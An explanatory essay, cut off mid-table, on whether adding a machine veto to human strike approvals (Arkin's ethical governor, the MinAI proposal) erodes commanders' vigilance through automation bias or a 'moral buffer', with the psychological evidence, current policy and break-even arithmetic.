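# Moral buffering and reduced human vigilance when a machine checks lethal decisions

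## How a machine check is added to a human decision to fire

Armed forces normally require a person to approve a strike. Since the late 2000s, a handful of roboticists and defence researchers have proposed adding software that checks a planned strike against the laws of war and can block it. If the software can block a strike that a person has already approved, the strike needs clearance from both, much as two officers must each turn a key to launch a nuclear missile. The person's decision is the human key, and the automated check is the machine key, or machine veto, which can block a strike but cannot order one.

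A machine check can stop a mistaken attack, for example when a tired officer working from an old map approves a strike on a building that is now a clinic. But people who know that a machine will catch their mistakes may look less carefully for them, and may come to treat their own approval as a formality. Psychologists have studied this loss of vigilance for decades, mostly in civilian settings. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, described its moral side with the term "moral buffer": a psychological distance, created by an interface or automated process, that lets people feel less responsible for harm.

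A wrongful strike is one that a careful reviewer with the available information would have refused. The practical question is whether requiring approval from both a person and a machine lets fewer of these strikes through than relying on a person alone. The offset is the reduction in the machine's benefit caused by people taking less care. A small offset leaves the pair safer than the person alone, but a large enough one would make the pair more dangerous.

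### The steps of a strike decision

Procedures differ between forces, but the sequence is roughly the same. Someone identifies a possible target. Analysts try to confirm what it is with other sensors or intelligence. Planners estimate how many civilians the weapon would harm. A commander approves or refuses, and an operator releases the weapon. This can take days for a planned attack on a building, or seconds for a ship under attack from drones.

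The person who approves a strike makes most of the moral judgments. *Drone warfare with a moral code*, a June 2026 essay in Engelsberg Ideas by David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, lists the questions that person has to settle. They must decide whether the target is a legitimate military one, how far to trust the intelligence behind the identification, and what the attack would achieve. They must also decide how many civilians it would probably hurt, whether that harm is proportionate, whether another method would kill fewer civilians, and whether there is time to wait.

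Vigilance is the checking the person actually does on such questions before approving. Researchers measure it by the information people seek, the time they spend or the errors they catch. They can tell little about it from an approval alone, because a commander presses the same button whether they spent ten minutes on the intelligence or glanced at the screen.

A machine key adds one more chance to stop the strike after a person presses the button and before the weapon is released. It is most useful when it fails in different ways from the person. Software that compares coordinates with a list of hospitals works just as well at four in the morning, when a person may be tired, but it cannot detect that the list is out of date.

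### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues designed the best-known system of this kind and built a prototype with US Army funding. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. It sits between the control software that proposes an armed robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Its purpose, in the designers' words, is "to force a second opinion" before the robot uses lethal force.

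Recognition software first assigns each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a measure of certainty. Planners set in advance how much certainty the mission requires. The governor then turns sensor data, map data and the proposed action into logical assertions, such as that the target lies inside the designated kill zone, that the system has identified it, or that it stands close to a cultural landmark. It recomputes these assertions each time the robot proposes an action.

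The governor then checks the prohibitions, each of which is a formula built from those assertions. For example, the rule that protects cultural property is true when the system has identified a target near a cultural landmark. If any active prohibition is true, the governor suppresses the attack.

If a strike breaks no prohibition, the governor checks whether the rules of engagement, the orders that define when a force may fire, also require it. One such obligation in the prototype is "Enemy convoys must be engaged." If no obligation applies, the governor suppresses the attack, because Arkin's team thought that being permitted to kill someone was too weak a reason to do it.

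Proportionality is the last test. The software starts with the most effective weapon and searches the positions from which the aircraft could release it. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage for the rest, and keeps the position with the least harm. Then it compares that harm with a table of tolerable losses, whose values the designers made up for the demonstration. The table permits no collateral damage at the lowest of five levels of military necessity and a great deal at the highest. If the harm exceeds the table's limit, the search starts again with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor suppresses the strike.

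To suppress an attack, the governor sends a message to a gateway in front of the weapons. The robot then continues its mission without firing, and the operator learns which rule stopped the attack.

Arkin's team tested the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack under the rule on cultural property. In another it found a convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor searched until it found a release position that spared both buildings, then permitted a bomb that might well kill the people in the taxi. This outcome was intended, because the governor applies a rule of proportionality, which tolerates some civilian deaths.

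Two features of the design limit what it can show about a human decision. First, everything in it depends on correct identification of the target, which the designers themselves called a major assumption. If the recognition software labels a wedding party as a gathering of troops, the later steps will use that label. Second, the first opinion in the demonstrations came from control software with a standing instruction to attack every enemy target it identified. Such software proposes the same attacks whether or not a governor checks them, but a person might not, and the design does not account for how a person's opinion could change when a check is certain to follow.

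### Who can overrule the machine

The rules for overriding the governor matter as much as its logic, because a check is weaker if people can switch it off. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan model this with one variable, permission to fire, which the governor sets to true or false. An operator's override flips that value, which gives four cases.

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final value | What happens |
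|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | The strike stays blocked |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | The operator commands fire against the governor's result |
| Permission to fire | No | Can fire | The system is under an obligation to fire |
| Permission to fire | Yes | Cannot fire | The operator cancels the permission |

The weapon can fire when exactly one of the two inputs is positive, a relation logicians call "exclusive or". The same override means "stop" when the governor has given permission and "shoot" when it has not, so an operator who misread the governor's current setting could request the opposite of what they wanted.

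Overriding a refusal takes many more steps than overriding a permission, which offers some protection against that mistake. To turn a refusal into a permission, the operator must first check off every prohibition the strike would break, each shown with an explanation. Two people, ideally the operator and his or her immediate superior, must then each send a separate coded authorisation. The system then reports the override to higher authorities, including legal counsel. A single operator can cancel a permission, and no explanation has to come first. Arkin and colleagues compared this to an emergency stop. They also thought it might be wise not to let operators override refusals at all, since then "the system can only err on the side of not firing".

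Only that last version is a machine key in the full sense. With the override in place, a refusal warns the operator and makes firing much harder, but does not prevent it. Firing after a refusal is easier when a person controls the robot directly. For that mode, the designers advised a "two-trigger" pull, in which the operator sees a warning that lists the apparent violations and may then fire anyway.

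Arkin and colleagues considered the operator's sense of responsibility. Their "responsibility advisor" is a program that takes the operator through each of the mission's obligations before launch, requires a click to accept each one, and ends with a screen on which the operator types his or her name. They expected people to be more careful about an override if they knew it would go straight to the lawyers. In a test, an experimenter playing a naive user logged on and prepared two missions, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. This showed that the screens worked, but the team left it to further experiments to find out whether an officer who has clicked through them all examines the target more carefully.

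### A check that only refuses protected targets

The governor assesses nearly everything a lawful attack involves, including proportionality, on which lawyers disagree. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, thought this too ambitious. They proposed "minimally-just" artificial intelligence, or MinAI, which leaves people to weigh harms and recognises a short list of what a weapon must not hit: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or already out of the fight. If the weapon detects any of these in the target area, it drops the order and follows a failsafe instruction.

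Galliott and Scholz describe a machine that suppresses lethal action people have ordered. This is much closer to a machine veto over a human decision than Arkin's governor, which mainly restrains a robot's own proposals. The idea also comes from people with some standing in defence research. By the time *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) was published, Scholz was chief executive of an Australian defence research centre for autonomous systems.

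Their argument rests on ordinary accidents of war, such as a missile striking a Red Cross facility or a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. They propose using the sensors that weapons already carry to abort such strikes. A short list of fixed rules needs less interpretation than a full ethical code, so it leaves less room for fatal errors of its own. They wanted governments to share the code and training images and to make the capability a recommended standard in the legal reviews that new weapons must undergo.

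Galliott and Scholz also considered two objections. The first was that an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store, which is a war crime. They replied that planners could spot anomalies by comparing marked sites with Red Cross records. The second was that an enemy could disguise a red cross by exploiting weaknesses in image recognition, much as researchers had altered stop signs so that a neural network read them as speed-limit signs. They replied that a later team's software, which first locates the sign in the whole scene, had recognised the same altered signs every time. They conceded that the question needed more research.

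Under the MinAI proposal, the weapon reacts only to the *unexpected* presence of a protected object. If the planners knew about the clinic and decided to strike anyway, the weapon does not override their decision. MinAI therefore guards against people failing to notice a protected object, but not against bad judgement about one they did notice. It also doesn't help most civilians, who carry no emblem, and even protecting the passenger train would need a longer list than the one Galliott and Scholz set out. The machine makes up for commanders being less careful about red crosses, but if they become less careful in general because "the weapon checks", nobody makes up for the rest, and a family in an unmarked car is worse off than before.

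Galliott and Scholz warned of a related problem. Operators who rely on a complex system for difficult decisions may find, when it fails, that their own moral skills have decayed. But they applied this warning to systems more ambitious than their own. For their own system, they wrote that "the associated risks are kept under control by normal military targeting processes". This assumes that adding the new check leaves those processes unchanged, which is the point in dispute.

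The broader idea of building moral limits into weapons has gained support as AI has improved. In 2014, a British commission chaired by Omand concluded that nobody could program an autonomous weapon to fight on land within the Geneva Conventions. By June 2026 he had changed his mind. In the essay for Engelsberg Ideas, he argued that commanders could give a machine explicit weights for military effect, civilian harm and uncertainty. He argued that the machine would probably make fewer errors than people under fire, and that the commander who set the weights would answer for the result. He was writing about situations where no human has time to decide, so his argument is not a case for a machine veto on human decisions, which he does not discuss.

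One of Omand's arguments still applies. He values the record that a machine's reasoning leaves, and Galliott and Scholz likewise want a log of every intervention. A force could use such a log to count how often its commanders approve strikes that the machine then stops. A rising count would be an early sign that commanders were becoming less vigilant, though it might also mean that targets were harder or the software more sensitive.

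### Three ways to arrange the two keys

How a machine check affects a person probably depends on what the person knows, and when.

In a human-first arrangement, the person decides and the machine checks afterwards. MinAI works this way. The commander knows a check will follow but approves without any result from the machine, which alerts the commander only when it blocks something.

In a machine-first arrangement, the machine clears the target and the person sees the result before deciding. For example, a screen might show "no protected sites detected" above the approval button. This message gives the commander useful information, but also a reason to stop looking for protected sites.

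In a blind arrangement, the person and the machine each assess the strike without seeing the other's result, and the strike goes ahead only if both results support it. The machine's answer therefore cannot influence the person's judgement in that case. But commanders still know the machine is there, and they will soon learn from experience how often its results differ from theirs.

Whether the human or the machine judges a target first depends partly on how the system is built and partly on how staff use it. Suppose a force installs a system in which a person decides to fire and the machine can then veto the decision. If the machine responds quickly, staff may start submitting doubtful targets just to see whether they pass, in which case the machine is judging first even if the manual says the person should.

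### How a human check can weaken

Researchers use several overlapping terms for these failures. Automation complacency means checking a task less than it needs because one believes a machine is handling it. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a comparison of West Point cadets with members of the public, divides the errors that automation bias produces into two types. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, and a stricter definition also requires that contrary information was available. Social loafing, which can occur without a machine, is making less effort on a shared task than on the same task done alone.

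Automation bias in the strict sense requires a machine output to rely on, so it occurs mainly in the machine-first arrangement. For example, the commander sees a clearance and approves without looking at the video that shows children in the yard. Complacency and loafing require only the knowledge that another check exists, so they can occur in all three arrangements, including the blind one. Moving the machine's check later therefore removes only part of the problem.

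People can also trust machines too little. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, treats over-trust and under-trust as risks of autonomous weapons. Both are relevant to the interface operators use to monitor or override a system. With a machine key, operators who trust the machine too little would habitually override its refusals. A veto that blocks many lawful strikes will encourage this habit, and a two-person rule slows it down but doesn't eliminate it.

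### What armed forces use in 2026

Most of the decision-support tools that militaries have given commanders propose targets or actions rather than veto them. Kahn and colleagues list the main ones in use. The United States has the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and computer vision to identify targets, and US commanders reportedly relied on it heavily in the war against Iran. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. Ukraine has Delta and similar programs, which merge battlefield data and suggest actions. How well people review the output of such systems is disputed.

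Planners also use software that estimates the civilian harm a given weapon would cause. It resembles the proportionality stage of Arkin's governor, but it gives its estimate to a person and does not block the strike. As far as the public record shows, no armed force has fielded a weapon that refuses a human-approved strike on legal grounds. The governor is still a prototype in simulation, and MinAI is still a proposal.

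The tools in service push towards having the machine recommend before the human decides, so experience with them is better evidence about automation bias than about the effect of a machine veto after the human decision. They also speed up the work. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps in which twenty people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. If a veto were added to a process that fast, commanders would already have very little time per target, and they may especially welcome the extra safeguard as a reason to spend even less.

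### Official rules on automation bias

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". When it published the directive, the department summarised the other main requirements: people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war, the weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions, and any AI in them must follow the department's ethical principles. None of these four requirements mentions automation bias by name. The closest is the requirement to take "appropriate care", but complacent commanders may sincerely believe they are taking such care when they are not.

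A writer in War on the Rocks has stressed that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. It requires human judgement, but not a human "in the loop" of each engagement. Nobody has fixed the appropriate level of judgement. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the weapon's surroundings. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. Congress may act separately. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill for 2027 that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human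 responsibility".

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is more direct. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed this non-binding 2023 text by October 2024. In the provision that Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This assumes that people who understand a machine's weaknesses will keep checking it, which is plausible for a tool with known faults but less obviously true for a safeguard that almost never fails.

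At the United Nations, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. By December, the CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) instead called for measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft does not specify the measures, but a neighbouring paragraph calls for realistic simulations of weapons in use, which could be used to measure whether operators still check. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the wording in March 2026 and asked states to identify the points in a weapon's use at which the risk would arise. This question matters for a machine veto because the answer depends on whether the machine's check comes before or after the human decision.

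All this has little legal weight. When the experts finished their report, Turkey said in a United Nations transcript that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports, has no clear content or settled legal status.

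## The argument that a machine check becomes a moral buffer

Cummings's idea of a moral buffer offers one reason why a commander might check a strike less carefully once a machine key is in place. Even an alert officer with plenty of time may feel that the killing is no longer quite their own decision, and so see less need to look. This differs from boredom or overload, which lead an officer to fail to look without any such change in their sense of responsibility.

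Cummings introduced the term "moral buffer" in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), an article about the interfaces of highly autonomous weapons. Her *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) gave a fuller version of the argument for engineers who build decision aids, which are software that organises information and often recommends what to do. She claimed only that "the possibility exists" of such a buffer wherever the software can harm people.

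### How the argument runs

The argument starts with the distance an interface puts between its user and the people the user harms, as when someone at a screen redirects a missile towards a target 1,000 miles away. The distance can be emotional as well as physical. Cummings gives the example of a military planning program whose help feature was a picture of a happy dog. She thought such a cheerful graphic could make it easier to feel detached while planning people's deaths.

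Next, people begin to treat the automation as an agent, especially if it does much on its own and shows little of how it works. Airline pilots, for example, ask "What is it doing?" about their flight computers. If the system is usually right, people may also treat it as a legitimate authority. They can then pass responsibility to it, telling themselves they only followed its recommendation. Finally, people who feel less responsible deliberate less. Cummings feared that commanders would retarget missiles in flight without the care they had given to older weapons, which took months of planning.

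Her best evidence for that last step is an experiment with simulated flights, in which people who had to justify their performance relied less blindly on automation and made fewer errors. It is reasonable to infer that people who feel less answerable might be less careful, but the experiment did not test this.

Cummings distinguishes the moral buffer from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for switching off one's self-condemnation in order to do something one would otherwise think wrong, for example by regarding the victims as less than human. Disengagement happens in a person's mind, whereas a moral buffer is an object or procedure that makes it less clear who decided. A buffer can make disengagement easier, but it can also affect a conscientious officer who has no wish to do wrong. If Cummings is right, choosing decent officers will not solve the problem, but redesigning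 their equipment might.

### The evidence on distance

Cummings relies heavily on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a memory study. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another person, the "learner", increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was working with Milgram, and the shocks were fake. Cummings reports that 70% of the volunteers refused when they could see the learner, compared with 35% when the learner was in a remote place.

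Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, reanalysed 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants in all. Their figures show that Cummings's 70% comes from an extreme version, in which volunteers had to hold the learner's hand against a metal plate. When the learner was merely in the same room, 60% refused. The versions that bear most on a machine key are these:

| Version of the experiment | Volunteers who went on to the strongest shock |
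|---|---|
| Learner in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, cries out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand to the plate | 12 of 40 |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow "volunteers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 |
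| Volunteer chooses the strength of the shocks | 1 of 40 |

Distance clearly mattered, and so did having an intermediary. When someone else pressed the switch, nearly everybody carried on. This result supports Cummings's argument better than the figures she quoted, although a machine key is a different sort of intermediary because it never does the harm on the commander's behalf.

The last row is a problem for Cummings's argument. Milgram's volunteers mostly went to the maximum shock when an authority urged them to, but almost never did when the choice was theirs. Cummings describes the users of weapon interfaces as decision makers rather than subordinates following orders. They may well face pressure from their superiors, but a machine that cannot order a strike does not add to that pressure.

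Milgram's data are also open to doubt. Each version of the experiment had only 20 or 40 volunteers, the experimenter often departed from the script, and many volunteers suspected a trick. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* draws on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. This weakens the popular story that most people will torture a stranger on request, but it fits the narrower idea that people hold back more when the harm seems real to them.

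Milgram's own explanation was that obedient people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and do not feel fully responsible. This is close to what Cummings thinks a computer can do to its user. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend that explanation but acknowledge a difficulty with it. When Milgram asked volunteers to divide up the responsibility, the fully obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people may blame themselves more afterwards than they did while pressing the switches. That's possible, but then the ratings cannot show that responsibility had shifted at the time. They also describe a rival explanation, that volunteers dreaded a face-to-face confrontation with the experimenter.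 On average, 55% went to the end in versions where stopping meant such a confrontation, against 11% in versions where it did not. Disagreeing with targeting software involves no such confrontation, so this explanation would not apply to it.

Cummings's other main source on distance is Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist. Grossman held that resistance to killing falls steadily with range, from hand-to-hand fighting to bombing and artillery, and that almost nobody refuses to fire from far away. But a bomber crew also works as a team and usually cannot see whom it kills, so supervision and poor visibility may explain the pattern as much as distance does.

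Drones now let operators watch their targets closely from far away. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 book chapter, Filler argues that constant high-definition surveillance often produces "cognitive combat intimacy" instead of detachment. Operators watch the consequences of their strikes at length, and some suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done or witnessed something that violates one's values. Filler thinks the absence of danger to the operator is a deeper problem than emotional distance.

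In *Unmanned Robotics & New Warfare*, Cummings (2010) described the readiness to kill at a distance as well documented and named it a "moral buffer". She also accepted that shared video might make strikes more ethical, since lawyers, politicians and commanders could all watch the same footage and agree on what to do. Güneysu is less hopeful in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, noting that American drone strikes hit weddings even though several people were usually watching the feed.

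Installing a veto does not change a commander's distance from the target, so the dispute over distance matters less for a machine key than it seems, even if Grossman is entirely right about range. If a veto weakens the human key through a moral buffer, it must be because people treat the machine as an agent or an authority, and the evidence for that is weaker.

### The evidence that people blame computers

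Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 male computer science students at a Californian university for 90 minutes each. They asked about two imaginary accidents, in which one computer gives a cancer patient too much radiation and another wrongly rejects a qualified job applicant. Most of the students (83%) thought computers could make decisions or have intentions, but only 21% consistently blamed the computer for the error. Their blame did not differ significantly according to whether the system ran alone, under a hospital orderly or under the attending physician.

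Cummings cites this study as showing that educated people hold computers at least partly responsible. That is true of about six of the students, and even they may have meant only that the computer helped cause the accident. Nearly all the reasons students gave for blaming the computer concerned its part in the chain of events, while most of their reasons for blaming people were that somebody had failed to meet a reasonable standard. A student could think both that a computer caused an accident and that the doctor should have checked. Friedman and Millett did not report whether students who blamed the computer blamed the people any less, which is what a moral buffer requires. The students were also judging other people's accidents, so they had no misconduct of their own to excuse.

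Her remaining example is APACHE, a hospital scoring system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it and then decide for themselves. Cummings worried that overworked staff would come to follow it by default because it had been right so often, and she imagined one of them saying that the computer had decided to turn off life support. The scenario is plausible, but she reported no case in which it had happened.

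There is good evidence for the first step of the argument, some for the idea that people see computers as agents, and very little for the claim that responsibility then moves from the person to the machine. Cummings herself wrote that the loss of moral responsibility among people working together through computers was poorly understood and deserved much more research.

### From decision aids to the ethical governor

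In 2010, two ethicists writing about drone operators applied the idea of a moral buffer to Arkin's ethical governor. They described a future robot that would analyse the camera images and warn its operator not to fire on civilians. They feared that operators would tell themselves the robot had made the decision, and would drift from controlling the weapon to monitoring it. They linked this to research on "locus of control", which is how much people believe they can control outcomes. People who see a clear link between their actions and the results tend to accept responsibility for those results, while people who think they have little control are more likely to go along with harmful decisions. The ethicists concluded that nobody could reasonably hold such operators responsible.

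They attributed the point about governors to Cummings, but her 2006 paper is about decision aids and does not mention governors. The difference matters because her reasoning does not automatically apply to governors. Her decision aids propose an action and the user goes along with it, whereas the robot in the 2010 example tells the operator not to shoot. An operator who obeys it and feels no responsibility has killed nobody. The buffer could do harm only when the robot raises no objection and the operator fires.

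### Whether a device that can only refuse creates a buffer

In medicine, the equivalent of a machine veto would be software that could keep life support on but never turn it off. A doctor could hardly tell a family that such software had decided to let their father die. Likewise, a commander with a machine key cannot say "the computer told me to", because the machine never recommends a strike and, if it blocks one, there is no killing to disown.

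A refusal might even make people more careful. A commander who approves a strike and then learns that there was a clinic beside the target may be frightened into studying the next map for longer. Dissent greatly reduced obedience in Milgram's experiments, where only 4 of 20 volunteers carried on when one of two experimenters told them to stop, and only 4 of 40 when two peers refused. But Econlib (2017), an economics website, quotes a later replication in which watching one other person refuse had no apparent effect on obedience. These results all concern whether people stop at the time, not how carefully they look the next time.

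Refusals would also be rare in a well-run force. If the machine blocked one approved strike in 200 and a commander approved ten a week, the commander would see two or three refusals a year and about 500 strikes go through. Whatever the commander learned from the refusals, nearly all of their experience would be of the machine allowing strikes they had approved.

The best reply in defence of the moral buffer argument is that people may read a machine's silence as approval. The doctor in the example could still tell the family that the machine had raised no objection, and a commander could say that the system would have stopped anything illegal. Filler imagines a decision maker reasoning, "I did not choose to kill; the system certified the risk as acceptable". Filler calls this use of machine outputs "moral insulation" and a "moral car wash", which lets leaders experience violence as technically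 authorised instead of personally owned. This description fits a machine that clears a decision at least as well as one that recommends it.

Güneysu's 2026 article offers a possible mechanism, taken from the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of massacres. Kelman thought that authorisation relieves people of the need to judge for themselves, and that routine then removes occasions to stop and think. He was writing about human hierarchies, but Güneysu extends the idea to autonomous weapons. Soldiers may treat a weapon's outputs as already justified because of its past success. They could come to treat a machine's veto the same way after it has let 500 strikes pass, even though it recommended none of them.

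Some people see this reassurance as a benefit. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes a future in which service members "fight in good conscience" because they trust that their leaders considered the moral issues when designing the technology. That trust could spare soldiers needless guilt about well-judged strikes, but it could equally reduce the doubt that would have led someone to look again.

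The strength of the reply depends on the design. It is strongest for Arkin's governor, which gives permission only when it finds an obligation to fire, so an operator who sees that result has received something very like an instruction. It is weaker for MinAI, which checks only for a short list of protected targets, though a commander could still misread its silence as a general clearance. The commander also has to approve a strike before seeing whether MinAI intervenes, so only the expectation of a check can affect that approval. After 500 uneventful strikes, however, that expectation may be nearly as reassuring as explicit clearance.

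### Loss of moral skill

Güneysu's main concern is a slower process called moral deskilling, an idea he takes largely from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. On this view, people learn to make good moral judgments through practice, as they learn a craft. If machines take over the judgments, experienced soldiers get out of practice and recruits never learn. Güneysu expects autonomous weapons to cause "slacking-off" among soldiers and, in the longer term, the decay of military ethics.

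Güneysu also reports objections to this view. Nigel Biggar thinks that soldiers who work with AI will become differently skilled rather than less skilled. Guha and Galliott (Galliott also co-proposed MinAI) called Vallor's expectation of deskilling speculative. Güneysu answers that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, so finding it in armies would be natural. He also sees early signs of it in the conduct of Israeli soldiers in Gaza, but grants that nobody yet knows how much of the dehumanisation there is due to AI. Anger, lax orders and the character of that war could explain the same conduct.

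Under a machine veto, the commander still has to make every judgment, so the veto does not directly reduce their practice. Deskilling would follow only if commanders had already stopped taking those judgments seriously. It is therefore a possible later consequence of a moral buffer or complacency, not separate evidence for either.

### Arkin's answer

Arkin thought that designers could prevent the shift of responsibility by making people accept it explicitly. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because nobody could justly be held responsible for crimes they caused. Arkin and colleagues replied that the problem is solvable if the system makes clear, at every stage, who is responsible for what. The responsibility advisor, with its clicks and typed name, is meant to do this. The program also shows real cases from the news that illustrate the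 ethical side of each obligation, and the design calls for ethicists' opinions on similar past missions. The designers admitted that expecting the advisor to solve every problem would be naive.

The advisor would certainly make it harder for an operator to deny responsibility at a court martial, but it may not make the operator *feel* responsible when deciding to fire. The operator accepts responsibility for a whole set of rules before the mission starts, and may not decide whether to fire on a particular building until hours later. After enough missions, clicking to accept could become routine. It might even become a moral buffer itself, because an operator who has ticked every box can feel that following the procedure has settled the ethical questions. Filler makes a related distinction between traceability, a record of how a decision came about, and accountability, which requires a person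 to answer for it.

Some indirect evidence supports each side. The flight experiment that Cummings cites suggests that people check more when they expect to have to justify themselves, which favours Arkin's plan to send overrides straight to the lawyers. Grzyb and Dolinski tried to make people feel more responsible in a shortened version of Milgram's experiment. They had some volunteers teach the learner the material first, so that the learner's mistakes would be partly their own. Of these volunteers, 77.5% still pressed all ten switches, against 90% of those who had only tested the learner. The difference was not statistically significant, although the teachers needed more prompting to continue. Being answerable to someone else may therefore affect behaviour more than feeling personally involved does. If so, the lawyers are a more promising part of Arkin's design than the typed name.

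Arkin's team planned follow-up experiments to compare how closely people follow the laws of war with and without the advisor. That comparison is right for evaluating the advisor, but a test of the moral buffer also needs a condition in which people make the same decisions without any machine check.

### Telling a moral buffer from inattention

If commanders with a machine key spent less time on each target and overlooked more clinics, that would show that their vigilance had fallen, but not why. Complacency and a moral buffer could each cause the same drop in checking. The commanders might feel less responsible, or they might feel just as responsible but have decided, sensibly or not, that their time was better spent on something the machine could not check.

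An experiment could separate moral buffering from reduced vigilance by giving officers all the relevant information. Each officer would receive a complete and accurate file on a proposed strike against a minor commander that will probably kill five civilians. Half would also be told that software will afterwards block any strike on a site marked with a red cross. All the officers would know that no such site is nearby, and those told about the software would know that it ignores proportionality. If the researchers confirmed that everyone had read and understood the file, inattention could not explain a difference between the groups. Sensible reliance on the software could not explain it either, because the software has no bearing on whether this strike is proportionate. If the officers who knew about the software approved more of these strikes, a moral buffer would be the most likely reason.

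Ratings of responsibility would help, provided that researchers collect them just after the decision, before anyone knows the result. After a bad outcome, people may blame the machine to protect themselves, or blame themselves out of remorse. Researchers should also test whether the ratings predict behaviour. If officers say they feel less responsible but check just as carefully and approve the same strikes, the buffer exists but does no harm.

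Researchers could also describe the same software to some officers as a sensor filter and to others as a legal reviewer. If Cummings is right that people hand responsibility to machines they see as agents or authorities, officers who are told it is a legal reviewer should check decisions less carefully than the others.

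## When two checks are safer than one: the arithmetic

A machine key that makes commanders less careful, whether through a moral buffer or inattention, can still save lives if it stops more wrongful strikes than the additional ones commanders let through. Simple algebra shows how good the machine has to be. The numbers in the example are illustrative, not measured.

### The break-even condition

Let h be the chance that a human working alone stops a wrongful strike, and h′ the chance that the same human stops it once a machine also checks. Let m be the chance that the machine stops a wrongful strike the human has passed. Alone, the human lets through a share 1 − h. With the machine, a strike has to get past both, so the share is (1 − h′)(1 − m). The pair is safer when

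(1 − h′)(1 − m) < 1 − h,

which rearranges to

m > (h − h′)/(1 − h′).

Suppose a commander stops 80% of wrongful strikes alone but only 60% when a machine also checks them. The commander now misses 40% instead of 20%, so the machine must stop half of the missed strikes just to restore the old level of safety. The break-even value of m, the share of the commander's misses that the machine stops, is therefore (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.5.

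The harm depends on the factor by which misses grow, so the same drop in vigilance does more harm in a careful force. A commander who goes from catching 80% of errors to catching 70% misses 50% more, and the machine must catch a third of those misses to keep the total from rising. One who goes from 95% to 85% misses three times as many, and the machine must catch two thirds. If the commander stops checking altogether, h′ is zero and the condition becomes m > h, so the machine must catch a larger share of errors than the commander used to.

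A machine that catches most errors can make up for a large drop in the commander's vigilance. If it catches 90% of the errors the commander misses (m = 0.9), and the commander still catches 80% of all errors, the share getting through falls from 20% to 2%. If the commander slips to 60%, the share falls only to 4%, which loses 2 of the possible 18 points of improvement, or a ninth. At m = 0.5, the same slip cancels the whole benefit, because 20% of errors still get through.

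The value of m is easy to overestimate because it measures how often the machine catches wrongful strikes that a human has already approved. These may be harder to catch than average, for example because the same faulty map misled both the human and the machine. A manufacturer that tests its software on all wrongful strikes could therefore report a figure that is too high.

### A machine that detects only some mistakes

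Galliott and Scholz's MinAI would look only for a short list of protected targets. Suppose that 70% of wrongful strikes are of a kind such a machine covers, and that it stops 95% of these and none of the rest. Suppose also that the commander slips from 80% to 60% on every kind of mistake, and misses both kinds equally often. Then m is 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665, which is above the break-even value. Out of 1,000 wrongful strikes that planners propose, these get through:

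| Kind of wrongful strike | Human alone | Human and machine |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the machine (700 proposed) | 140 | 14 |
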